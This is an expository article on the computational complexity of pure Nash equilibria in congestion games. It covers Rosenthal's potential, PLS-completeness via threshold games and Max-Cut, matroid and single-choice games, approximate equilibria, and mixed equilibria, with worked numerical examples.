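# Deciding Whether a Congestion Game Has a Pure Nash Equilibrium, and How the Number of Strategies Affects the Difficulty

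## The games, the question and the ways to measure its difficulty

A congestion game is a mathematical model of players who share resources, such as drivers sharing roads, computing jobs sharing machines, or wireless users sharing channels. Each player chooses which resources to use, and her cost depends on how many others choose the same ones. The American economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. A pure Nash equilibrium, or pure equilibrium for short, is an outcome in which no player would gain by changing only her own choice.

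Rosenthal's original games always have a pure equilibrium. Extensions of them may have none, for example when drivers disagree about how bad a crowded road is, or when a lorry takes up more of the road than a car. Trying every outcome would settle whether such a game has an equilibrium, but this takes too long for large games. Complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time an algorithm needs to solve them, can often show whether a better method is likely to exist. The answer depends heavily on the number of strategies, a phrase that can mean several different things.

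### Games, profiles and equilibria

A finite game consists of n players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a rule that fixes every player's payoff, or her cost, for each profile. A profile is a choice of one strategy for every player, so a game with p strategies per player has p^n profiles. A profile is a pure equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only her own strategy, even if she could do equally well.

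Some very small games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. In all four profiles, the loser would have won by showing the other side. John Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, in which players may randomise over their strategies, but a pure equilibrium does not allow randomising.

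In a congestion game a strategy is a set of resources. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, gives the standard definition. There are m resources, and each resource r has a cost function dᵣ, which assigns a cost to every possible number of users. In a profile s, the load xᵣ(s) is the number of players whose strategy contains r. Player i, whose strategy is the set sᵢ, pays

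cᵢ(s) = Σ dᵣ(xᵣ(s)), summed over all resources r in sᵢ.

The load vector lists the loads of all resources. In a network congestion game, the resources are the edges of a road network and a player's strategies are the paths from her origin to her destination. In a single-choice game ("singleton" in most of the literature), every strategy is exactly one resource. A much-studied example is routing over parallel links, where each player sends her traffic over one of m links between the same two points. *Nash Equilibria, the Price of Anarchy and the Fully Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, a survey by Gairing, Lücking and colleagues, covers this case.

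The formula assumes common costs, meaning that every user of a resource has the same cost. With player-specific costs, each player has her own cost function for each resource. *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Player-Specific Network Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Skopalik, 2008) motivates these costs with the example of drivers, some of whom prefer freeways and others scenic roads. In a weighted game, players add different amounts to the load. Anonymous games are a broader class, in which each player's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on how many others choose each strategy. An unweighted single-choice game in which every player may use every resource is anonymous, even with player-specific costs.

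### Three drivers and two roads

Ann, Bea and Cleo each drive to work on road A or road B. The costs are common:

| Users on the road | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of A to each user | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Cost of B to each user | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This is a single-choice game with n = 3 and two strategies per player, so it has 2^3 = 8 profiles. We test a profile by comparing each driver's delay with the delay she would have after switching roads, which adds one to the other road's load.

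| Ann, Bea, Cleo | Load vector (A, B) | Their costs | After switching alone | Pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | (3, 0) | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 3, 3 | No |
| A, A, B | (2, 1) | 4, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 6 | Yes |
| A, B, A | (2, 1) | 4, 3, 4 | 4, 6, 4 | Yes |
| B, A, A | (2, 1) | 3, 4, 4 | 6, 4, 4 | Yes |
| A, B, B | (1, 2) | 1, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4 | Yes |
| B, A, B | (1, 2) | 4, 1, 4 | 4, 5, 4 | Yes |
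| B, B, A | (1, 2) | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 5 | Yes |
| B, B, B | (0, 3) | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | No |

Six profiles are pure Nash equilibria, but they are not equally good. The total cost is 11 when two drivers use A and 9 when two use B.

### Deciding, finding, and finding the best

One can put three different tasks to an algorithm: decide whether the game has a pure equilibrium, find one, or find the best one.

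Deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is trivial in Rosenthal's games, because every such game has one. Finding an equilibrium can still take a long time. In games that may have no pure equilibrium, deciding is no longer trivial, and a method that finds an equilibrium whenever one exists also answers the decision question.

Gairing and colleagues list several ways to define the "best" equilibrium, including the lowest sum of the players' costs and the lowest maximum cost for any single player. In the drivers' game, the equilibria with two cars on B are better by the first measure, with a total cost of 9 rather than 11. All six equilibria tie by the second, because the largest individual cost is 4 in each. Serna (2026), in the lecture slides *Pure Nash Equilibria*, uses a yes-or-no version: is there a pure equilibrium in which the first player gets a payoff of at least v? Rosenthal's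 games always have a pure equilibrium, but they may not have one that meets this condition.

### The complexity classes

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Checking whether a given profile is a pure Nash equilibrium is in P if the strategies are given as a list and costs are easy to compute. The algorithm tries each of the n players' other p − 1 strategies, as in the drivers' table.

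NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. One example is three-colouring, the problem of deciding whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe there is none. Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is in NP whenever an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a given profile is an equilibrium, since the equilibrium itself is the proof.

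A problem is called NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if it is not a yes-or-no question. Finding the best equilibrium is often NP-hard. *Congestion Games on Weighted Directed Graphs, with Applications to Spectrum Sharing* (2012) gives an example in which the players are nodes of a network, each player picks one of three channels, and only neighbours on the same channel disturb her. A pure equilibrium always exists, but an equilibrium in which no player is disturbed is exactly a three-colouring of the network. An algorithm that found the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would therefore also solve three-colouring.

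PLS, short for polynomial local search, covers a different kind of task: finding a solution that no small change improves. A problem belongs to PLS if there are polynomial-time algorithms that produce a starting solution, compute the value of any solution, and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. Kesselheim (2020) illustrates the class with Max-Cut in the lecture notes *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*. In Max-Cut, one splits the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have a large total weight. His example has four nodes and six links of weights 1 to 6. One split has weight 15, and moving any single node to the other group reduces the weight to 12 or less, so this split is a local optimum, although another split reaches 17. Finding a local optimum for arbitrary weights is PLS-complete, which means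 it is as hard as any problem in the class. Each step of the local search is quick, but there may be exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

A potential is a single function of the strategy profile that falls whenever one player lowers her own cost by switching strategies. If a game has a potential, any profile where no single player's switch lowers it is a pure equilibrium, and finding such a profile is a local search problem.

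PLS-complete problems are probably not NP-hard. As Yannakakis points out, they cannot be unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short proofs. Suppose one could settle three-colouring by repeated calls to a local-search solver. A record of those calls, with the local optima filled in, would be a short, checkable proof that a network has no three-colouring, and hardly anyone expects such proofs to exist for every network that lacks a three-colouring. PLS-completeness therefore concerns the difficulty of finding something that must exist, while NP-completeness concerns the difficulty of deciding whether something exists. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that finding a mixed equilibrium in a network congestion game is complete for another class, CLS, which is a subclass of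 PLS, even when each edge's cost is proportional to its load.

The remaining terms deal with problems in which one number, the parameter k, is small while the rest of the input is large. A problem is in XP for the parameter k if an algorithm solves it in time n^f(k) for some function f, where n is the size of the input. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a group of n people contains k who all know one another by testing every set of k people. This takes roughly n^k steps, which is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent grows with k.

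A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if it can be solved in time f(k) multiplied by a power of n whose exponent does not depend on k. An example is choosing k nodes of a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. An algorithm can take any link with no chosen end, try each of its two ends, since one of them must be chosen, and repeat. After k choices there are at most 2^k branches, and each takes little work. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, a running time of 2^k · n is about a million steps, while n^k is 10^30.

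Researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems are not FPT. The standard example is the question about k mutual acquaintances, and an FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for this question too. Some problems are harder still, such as colouring a network with k colours. This is NP-complete even at k = 3, so it is not in XP with k as the parameter unless P equals NP.

### How the game is written down

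All these classes measure time against the length of the input, so the same game can be easy or hard depending on how it is described.

The textbook description of a game is a full payoff table with an entry for each of the p^n profiles. Given the table, an algorithm can go through the entries and test each for profitable switches. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, show that this takes only logarithmic memory on top of the table. But the table can be much larger than the cost functions. For 50 drivers and two roads, it has 2^50 entries, about 10^15, whereas the two cost functions are 100 numbers. Kesselheim gives the general count for common costs: nm numbers describe the cost functions, while the number of profiles can be as large as 2^(nm). For this reason, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) remark in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that the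 problem is computationally meaningful only if there are many players and the payoffs are given implicitly.

Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium can be hard when the game has a short description. Gottlob and colleagues consider games in which each player has three actions and her payoff depends on at most three other players. Her payoff table then needs at most 3^4 = 81 entries, so a game with n players needs at most 81n. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in this form. The difficulty is measured by running time relative to input length, and the input is no longer exponentially long in n, so an algorithm that takes exponentially many steps no longer counts as polynomial.

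Serna distinguishes three levels of description, and *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) reports the complexity of the existence question for each:

| Form | Strategies | Payoffs | Checking a profile | Deciding existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Listed one by one | Full table | Polynomial | In P |
| General | Listed one by one | A program computes them | Polynomial | NP-complete |
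| Implicit | All strings of 0s and 1s of a given length | A program computes them | coNP-complete | Σ₂-complete, one level above NP |

Checking is harder in the last row because a player may have exponentially many strategies, and it can be hard even with one player. In Serna's example, the only player's strategy is a string of 0s and 1s. A string that begins with 0 has payoff 0. A string that begins with 1 has payoff 1 if its remaining digits satisfy a given logical formula, and 0 otherwise. The string of all zeros is a pure equilibrium exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so checking whether it is an equilibrium is coNP-complete.

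Network games also leave the strategies unlisted, but in a milder way. Fabrikant and colleagues draw a network in which each of three players travels from S to T through X, through Y, or through X and then Y. The costs for one, two and three users are 2, 3, 5 on SX; 4, 6, 7 on SY; 1, 2, 8 on XY; 2, 3, 6 on XT; and 1, 5, 6 on YT. If the players take SXYT, SXT and SYT, their costs are 9, 5 and 9. The third player can lower its cost to 5 + 3 = 8 by switching to SXT. The first player's cost is then 7, which it can lower to 5 by switching to SYT. The resulting profile is a pure equilibrium with costs 5, 6 and 6.

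A small network can have too many paths to list. If 31 junctions stand in a row with two roads between each junction and the next, the network has 60 edges but 2^30 paths from one end to the other, more than a billion. A player can still find her best reply quickly by giving each edge the cost it would have with her on it and running an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. So checking whether a profile is an equilibrium takes polynomial time, which is not guaranteed when strategies are arbitrary strings. A running time that is polynomial in p, however, is useless here.

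The number of players, n, can be written in binary or in unary. A million takes 20 digits in binary and a million strokes in unary. Serna's forms use unary, which barely lengthens the input when it already describes the players one by one. Binary makes sense when the players are interchangeable and a formula gives the costs. It sets a much stricter standard, because an algorithm that looks at each player once already takes time exponential in the length of the input.

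Some problems meet that standard. *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) shows how to find a pure equilibrium in two-strategy games where all players have the same payoff function, using a number of payoff look-ups proportional to log n. The algorithm does a binary search on the number of players who use the first strategy. If another player would gain by switching to that strategy, an equilibrium exists at a higher number; otherwise, one exists at the current number or lower. About 20 rounds are enough for a million players.

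### Strategies, resources and qualities

"A fixed number of strategies" can refer to p, the number of strategies open to each player, or to m, the number of resources in the game. Both are 2 in the drivers' game, and they are always equal in a single-choice game where every player may use every resource. But if there are 1,000 machines and each job can run on only two of them, then p is 2, m is 1,000, and the load vector has 1,000 entries. In the network with 60 edges and a billion paths, p is much larger than m. Fixing m limits p to at most 2^m, the number of subsets of m resources, but fixing p does not limit m. Fixing n, the number of players, is a separate restriction.

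A third number, Q, comes from the contest game in *The Contest Game for Crowdsourcing Reviews* (Mavronicolas and Spirakis, 2023), where each of n reviewers chooses a quality from 1 to Q for her review. Every reviewer can choose any quality, so Q is the number of strategies per player. Each quality has a load, as a resource does, but a reviewer's payment may depend on the loads of all the qualities, whereas the cost of a road depends only on its own load. A result for a fixed m therefore does not carry over to a fixed Q or a fixed p without a new argument, and the answers do differ.

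## Common costs: an equilibrium always exists, but finding it can be hard

Rosenthal proved in a few lines that every congestion game with common costs has a pure equilibrium. His proof shows that each of these games has a potential and that every improving move lowers it. No profile can therefore come up twice, so players who keep improving must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, so finding an equilibrium can be hard even though one always exists.

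### Rosenthal's potential

For a profile s, the potential is

Φ(s) = Σ [dᵣ(1) + dᵣ(2) + … + dᵣ(xᵣ(s))], summed over all resources r.

Φ is what the total cost would be if the users of each resource arrived one at a time and each incurred the cost for the number of users present when she arrived, herself included.

Suppose one player changes her strategy and everyone else keeps theirs. If she leaves a resource r that had load x, its sum loses the last term, dᵣ(x), which was her cost there. If she joins a resource r that had load x, its sum gains the term dᵣ(x + 1), which is her new cost there. Resources in both her old and new strategies keep their loads. The potential therefore changes by exactly the change in her cost.

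Some profile minimizes the potential. No player can lower her cost by switching strategies there, because that would lower the potential further, so it is a pure equilibrium. The argument works for any number of resources m and strategies p, and it doesn't require costs to rise with the load. It does require that all users of a resource incur the same cost from it and add the same amount to its load. With player-specific costs, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, and weighted games may also have no pure equilibrium.

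In the game with three drivers and two roads, the potential takes these values:

| Load vector (A, B) | Potential | Total cost to the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 | 18 |
| (2, 1) | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 11 |
| (1, 2) | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | 9 |
| (0, 3) | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 | 15 |

If all three drivers are on A and one moves to B, her cost drops from 6 to 3 and the potential drops from 11 to 8. The six equilibria all have potential 8, although their total costs differ. The potential only tracks progress toward an equilibrium and, as Fabrikant and colleagues remark, does not measure social welfare.

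Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved that only congestion games, up to inessential changes, have a potential that changes by exactly as much as the cost of the player who moves. Local search works as long as the potential and the mover's cost change in the same direction. Under this looser definition, Fabrikant and colleagues can turn any problem in PLS into a game whose pure equilibria are the problem's solutions.

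Repeated improvement is quick when the costs are small numbers. If all costs are whole numbers between 0 and C, the potential is at most nmC and falls by at least 1 with each improving move, so there are at most nmC moves. With ten players, 20 resources and costs up to 1,000, that is at most 200,000 moves. But a cost of a billion billion takes only 19 digits to write down. C can therefore be exponentially large in the length of the input, in which case the bound no longer guarantees that the process is quick.

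### Minimising the potential with a flow

Minimizing the potential directly is one way to avoid a long sequence of moves. Fabrikant and colleagues do this in polynomial time for network games in which all players share the same origin and destination and costs never fall as the load rises.

The algorithm replaces each edge of the network with n parallel copies, each of which can carry one player. The copies have costs d(1), d(2), …, d(n), where d is the cost function of the original edge. The algorithm then sends n units from the origin to the destination at the lowest total cost. This is the minimum-cost flow problem, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve in whole units. Because d never decreases, a minimum-cost flow that sends k units along an original edge can use its first k copies, at a total cost of d(1) + … + d(k). This sum is the edge's contribution to the potential, so the minimum-cost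 flow gives a profile with the lowest potential.

Take their network from the previous section, in which three players travel from S to T. Its five edges become 15 copies:

| Edge | Prices of the three copies | Copies in the cheapest flow |
|---|---|---|
| SX | 2, 3, 5 | 2 and 3 |
| SY | 4, 6, 7 | 4 |
| XY | 1, 2, 8 | none |
| XT | 2, 3, 6 | 2 and 3 |
| YT | 1, 5, 6 | 1 |

The flow sends two players along SXT and one along SYT, at a total price of 15. The players reached this same equilibrium earlier by two improving moves. Those moves lowered the potential from 18 to 17 and then to 15, matching the movers' savings of 1 and 2.

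The number of paths doesn't matter here. The network with 60 edges and more than a billion paths would need only 6,000 edge copies for 100 players. Players making best replies may take much longer to reach an equilibrium than the algorithm does. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) constructs games with a shared origin and destination, and starting profiles from which every sequence of best replies is exponentially long. Slow convergence by improving moves therefore does not prove that finding an equilibrium is hard.

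No polynomial-time method is known for finding a pure equilibrium when players have different origins and destinations. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that this problem is PLS-complete. Finding a pure equilibrium is also PLS-complete in games without a network, where strategies can be arbitrary sets of resources, even when the game is symmetric, meaning all players choose from the same strategies.

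The proof for symmetric games starts with a game in which the players have different sets of strategies. It adds a new resource for each player and includes that resource in all of her strategies. Each new resource has zero cost for one user and a very large cost for two or more. Every player is then allowed to choose any strategy in the game. In equilibrium no two players use the same new resource, so exactly one player uses a strategy from each original set. Removing the new resources gives an equilibrium of the original game.

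In each of the three kinds of game, some profiles are exponentially many improving moves away from every equilibrium. PLS-completeness alone does not imply this, but these constructions preserve the long searches of the problems they start from. Finding an equilibrium that the players could reach by improving moves from a given starting profile is even harder. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

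### Threshold games and maximum cuts

The original proof for networks is very intricate. Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler one based on what they call threshold games. These games also show that the problem is hard even when players have very few strategies.

In a threshold game, each player has two strategies, Out and In. Out consists of one private resource, whose fixed cost is the player's threshold. In consists of a set of resources that other players may also use. A player prefers In whenever its cost is below her threshold.

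These games can encode Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups of nodes. Each node becomes a player, and each link becomes a resource in the In strategies of the two players at its ends. The resource costs nothing if one player uses it and costs the link's weight if both do. A player's threshold is half the total weight of her links.

The cost to a player who is In is the total weight of her links to other players who are In. If this is more than half the total weight of all her links, she does better by going Out. Moving her node to the other group then also increases the weight of the cut, because more of her link weight runs between the groups. The same reasoning applies to a player who is Out, so the pure equilibria are exactly the splits where moving a single node can't increase the weight of the cut.

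Suppose Ann, Bea and Cleo are three linked nodes. The link between Ann and Bea has weight 2, the one between Ann and Cleo has weight 4, and the one between Bea and Cleo has weight 6. Ann's links weigh 6 in total, Bea's 8 and Cleo's 10, so their thresholds are 3, 4 and 5. The game has eight profiles:

| Players who are In | Costs to Ann, Bea, Cleo | After switching alone | Potential | Weight of the cut | Pure equilibrium? |
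|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 0 | No |
| Ann | 0, 4, 5 | 3, 2, 4 | 9 | 6 | No |
| Bea | 3, 0, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Cleo | 3, 4, 0 | 4, 6, 5 | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| Ann, Bea | 2, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 10 | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| Ann, Cleo | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 8, 5 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Bea, Cleo | 3, 6, 6 | 6, 4, 5 | 9 | 6 | No |
| All three | 6, 8, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 0 | No |

Both equilibria separate Cleo from the other two, which gives the heaviest cut. In every row, the potential equals the total weight of all links, 12, minus half the weight of the cut. The same relation holds for every game built this way, with that game's own total weight, so each improving move raises the weight of the cut by twice what the player saves.

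Finding a locally maximal cut is PLS-complete, so finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete even when every player has only two strategies. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) shows that the problem remains PLS-complete when each of the two strategies also contains at most five resources. The proof uses a similar construction, starting from networks in which each node has at most five links.

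To extend the result to road networks, Ackermann and colleagues represent the threshold game as a grid with n rows and n columns. Player i starts at the left end of row i and wants to reach the bottom of column i. All roads lead right or down. A step down is free, while a step to the right in row i costs i times a large number D. Because steps to the right cost more in lower rows, a player who enters the grid goes right along her own row until she reaches her column, then straight down.

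Any two of these routes meet at exactly one crossing, which has the same cost as the resource the two players share in the threshold game. Each player also has a direct road from her origin to her destination, whose cost is her threshold plus the fixed cost of her steps to the right. With D = 100, the direct roads for Ann, Bea and Cleo cost 3, 204 and 605. Bea's route, for instance, costs 200 for one step to the right in row 2, plus 2 if she meets Ann and 6 if she meets Cleo, so she faces the same choice as in the table.

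Each player in a large grid has many paths to choose from, but only two can ever be a best reply. A further adjustment to the costs makes the construction work with two-way roads.

### Few players or few resources

Threshold games need many players and many resources. Ackermann and Skopalik asked what happens when one of these numbers is fixed.

Fixing the number of players makes the problem easy if the strategies are listed explicitly, since with three players and p strategies each, there are only p³ profiles to check. In a network, p can be exponential in the network's size. Ackermann and Skopalik prove that three players are enough for PLS-completeness in restricted network games, where costs are common but some edges are closed to some players, as narrow roads may be closed to lorries.

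The construction encodes a Max-Cut problem in the paths of three players. One player's path specifies a group for every node and a proposed move of one node. The other two players pass through a series of small subnetworks, one for each link in each of two copies of the problem. Their routes through each subnetwork record which groups the link's two ends belong to, and heavy penalties ensure that the record is correct.

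The player who chooses the split has a cost proportional to the weight of the links it fails to cut, plus a much smaller cost proportional to the weight that would remain uncut after her proposed move. The smaller cost leads her to propose the best available move. If that move improves the cut, she lowers her cost by switching to a path that uses the second copy of the problem, in which the proposed split has become the current one. She has no such path only when the split is a local optimum. Ackermann and Skopalik left open whether two players are enough, and what happens with a fixed number of players when every edge is open to everyone.

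The problem is easy when the number of resources, m, is fixed. Each resource has a load from 0 to n, so there are at most (n + 1)^m load vectors. The potential depends only on the load vector, not on which player uses which resource. Each improving move lowers the potential, so no load vector can occur twice and the moves must stop after fewer than (n + 1)^m steps. Ackermann and Skopalik give this argument with the slightly smaller figure n^m, which doesn't allow for unused resources.

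With ten players and four resources, there are at most 11^4 = 14,641 load vectors. If each player can choose any non-empty set of resources, she has 15 strategies, and the game has 15^10 profiles, or about 577 billion. With 100 players, there are at most about 104 million load vectors, while even two strategies per player would give 2^100 profiles, roughly 10^30. The bound does not depend on the size of the costs, and it places the problem in XP for the parameter m.

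This does not contradict the hardness of threshold games. Each player in a threshold game has a private resource, so the number of resources m is larger than the number of players n, and (n + 1)^m grows exponentially with n.

Fixing p does help in a symmetric game. If all players choose from the same p strategies, the number of players using each strategy determines all the loads and hence the potential. There are at most (n + 1)^p ways to divide the players among the strategies, so the moves stop within that many steps. The ticket construction does not keep p fixed. It gives every player the strategies of all the players, so it turns a game with two strategies per player into a symmetric game with 2n strategies. With common costs, then, the problem stays hard for a fixed p only when players have different strategies to choose from.

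### Single resources and matroids

In some games, a pure equilibrium is easy to find even when the numbers of players, resources and strategies are all unlimited. The simplest are single-choice games. Samuel Ieong and colleagues proved that players in these games reach a pure equilibrium after a polynomial number of improving moves from any starting profile.

The proof avoids large costs by replacing them with ranks. A game with n players and m resources has at most nm different cost values, one for each resource and load. The proof lists the different values in increasing order and replaces each cost with its position in the list. In the drivers' game, the costs 1, 4, 6 of road A become 1, 3, 5, and the costs 3, 4, 5 of road B become 2, 3, 4. A player in a single-choice game only compares one cost with another, so she makes the same choices as before. But the potential is now a sum of n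 ranks, each at most nm, so it is at most n²m, and it still falls by at least 1 with every move. For 100 players and 50 machines, this allows at most 500,000 moves, even if the original costs have a thousand digits.

The method fails when players add up the costs of several resources. If three resources cost 1, 2 and 10, the first two together cost less than the third. But their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, so the two options look equally good when ranks are added instead.

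Ranks still work for one important class of larger strategies, those that form the bases of a matroid. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (Takazawa, 2024) defines this to mean that, for any two of a player's strategies S and S′ and any resource in S but not in S′, she can replace that resource in S with some resource in S′ but not in S and still have a valid strategy. All her strategies then contain the same number of resources, called the rank of the matroid. A player who must choose any three of ten machines has strategies of this kind. So does a player who must choose a spanning tree of a network, which is a set of links that connects all the nodes without forming a loop.

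When each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid, a best reply can be split into swaps of one resource for another, none of which raises the player's cost. Each swap involves comparing only two costs, so only the order of the costs matters. Ackermann and colleagues prove that n players sharing m resources reach an equilibrium after at most n²m·k best replies, where k is the largest rank of any player's matroid. Suppose ten players each choose a spanning tree in a network of ten nodes, with a link between every two nodes. Each player has 10^8 possible trees, but there are only 45 links and each tree uses nine, so the players need at most 100 × 45 × 9 = 40,500 best replies.

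No condition on the players' individual strategy sets weaker than the matroid condition can guarantee fast convergence. If a player's strategies do not satisfy the matroid condition, even after removing those that are never better than another, she must sometimes weigh one resource against two or more. Ackermann and colleagues connect such choices so that the players' moves imitate a binary counter running from 0 to 2^n − 1. In a threshold game, players likewise weigh one private resource against several shared ones.

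A small change to a spanning-tree game can make finding a pure equilibrium PLS-complete. In the modified game, each player builds a tree on some of the nodes of a network, and each link of her tree stands for a fixed route through that network. The resources are the edges along these routes, so exchanging one tree link for another can change many of the resources she uses.

Kleer and Schäfer identify further classes of games in which an algorithm can minimise the potential in polynomial time. These classes include network games in which the players share an origin but have different destinations, and symmetric games in which each strategy must be a basis of two matroids at once.

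*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find a pure perfect equilibrium in polynomial time in two of the easy classes, symmetric matroid games and network games with a shared origin and destination. Perfect equilibria are more robust than ordinary ones because they remain reasonable when every player may choose any strategy by mistake with a tiny probability. In general potential games, finding a pure perfect equilibrium is PLS-complete, as is finding an ordinary pure equilibrium.

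### How many resources a strategy uses

The lowest potential always gives an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not have the lowest potential. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, study the harder task of finding the minimum. They classify games by the largest number of resources in any strategy. When costs never fall as the load rises, the results are as follows, with running times up to a constant factor:

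| Largest number of resources in a strategy | All players have the same strategies | Players may have different strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nm | n³m³ |
| 2 | n³m³ | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In a symmetric single-choice game, the players can reach an equilibrium by entering one at a time, each choosing the resource with the lowest cost given earlier choices. In the drivers' game, Ann takes A at a cost of 1. Bea takes B at a cost of 3, since joining Ann would cost 4. Cleo's cost is 4 on either road, and either choice gives an equilibrium. Earlier players have no reason to switch. If a later player joins Ann's road, no other road had a lower cost for her, and Ann faces the same alternatives. If she joins a different road, that road only becomes less attractive to Ann. Bilò and colleagues also prove that all equilibria of such a game have the same potential, as the drivers'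 six equilibria do, so this method always finds the minimum potential.

For symmetric games with two resources per strategy, finding an equilibrium reduces to matching points in pairs. Each resource becomes n points, where n is the number of players: one point for its first user, one for its second, and so on. Each strategy allows a connection between any point of one of its resources and any point of the other, and the connection's weight is the sum of the two corresponding costs. Choosing n connections that share no points and have the lowest total weight gives a profile with the lowest potential, which is an equilibrium. Efficient algorithms exist for matching in pairs, but strategies with three resources would require matching in triples, which is NP-hard.

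NP-hardness in the table does not mean that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is NP-hard. In threshold games, for example, the lowest potential corresponds to the heaviest cut, which is NP-hard to find, whereas an equilibrium only requires a cut that cannot be improved by moving a single node to the other side.

Finding an equilibrium and minimising the potential differ most clearly in difficulty when costs fall as the load rises, as when users share the fixed price of a facility. Bilò and colleagues show that minimising the potential is then NP-hard even if every strategy is a single resource, every player has only two strategies and all resources have the same cost function. Players in these games nevertheless reach an equilibrium after a polynomial number of moves, because the rank argument for single-choice games holds whether costs rise or fall.

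Finding the equilibrium with the lowest total cost can also be much harder than finding just any equilibrium. Ackermann and colleagues prove this with a game in which n players choose spanning trees in a network of n nodes, and a link has zero cost when exactly n − 1 players use it and a positive cost otherwise. If the network has a closed tour that visits every node once, each player can take the tour and leave out a different link. Every link of the tour then has n − 1 users, so the total cost is zero. A total cost of zero is possible only if such a tour exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Yet best replies always lead to some equilibrium of this game in polynomial time.

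### Approximate equilibria

Since exact equilibria are hard to find in general, one might settle for a profile that is nearly stable. In a ρ-approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce her cost by more than a factor of ρ. If ρ is 2, for example, a player whose cost is 10 may be able to lower it to 5, but not to 4.

Allowing this much slack doesn't help in general. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2008 that finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable factor ρ. A standard rounding technique finds profiles whose potential is close to a local minimum, but as Fabrikant and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that each player is close to their own best response. A saving that is tiny compared with the whole potential may be most of one player's cost.

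Approximate equilibria are easier to find if costs do not grow too steeply. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for costs that are polynomials with non-negative coefficients. If the cost of a resource is a fixed amount plus a multiple of its load, the algorithm guarantees an approximation factor of 2 + ε, for any ε > 0, in time polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is d^O(d), which is constant for fixed d but grows quickly with d.

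The algorithm first gives each player the strategy that would have the lowest cost if she were alone. It then sorts the players into blocks by that cost, from highest to lowest. Players within a block have broadly similar costs, which prevents a long series of relatively tiny improvements.

The algorithm then works through the blocks in order. In each phase, players in the current block move only if they can cut their cost by a factor slightly greater than 2 (for degree 1), while players in the next block move for almost any improvement. When no such moves remain, the algorithm fixes the current block's strategies permanently. The players who move later have much lower costs, and the next block is already close to an equilibrium of its own, so later moves have little effect on the players whose strategies are fixed.

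The factor of 2 arises because, with costs of degree 1, the potential of any profile very close to an equilibrium is at most about twice the minimum. This limits how much later moves can change.

The algorithm requires non-negative coefficients. If the fixed part of a cost can be negative, as in 3x − 2, the problem is again PLS-complete for every factor ρ computable in polynomial time. The same is true if the degree of the polynomials can grow with the number of players.

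### Allowing mixed equilibria

Another way to relax the problem is to let players randomise. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one. In September 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues settled the exact difficulty of this task for network congestion games by proving it CLS-complete.

CLS consists of the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD, the class that captures the difficulty of finding mixed equilibria in arbitrary games. Finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game could therefore be as hard as finding a pure one only if PPAD contained all of PLS. There is still strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a mixed equilibrium. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2021 that the problem is CLS-complete for general congestion games, but the strategies in their games were not paths in a network.

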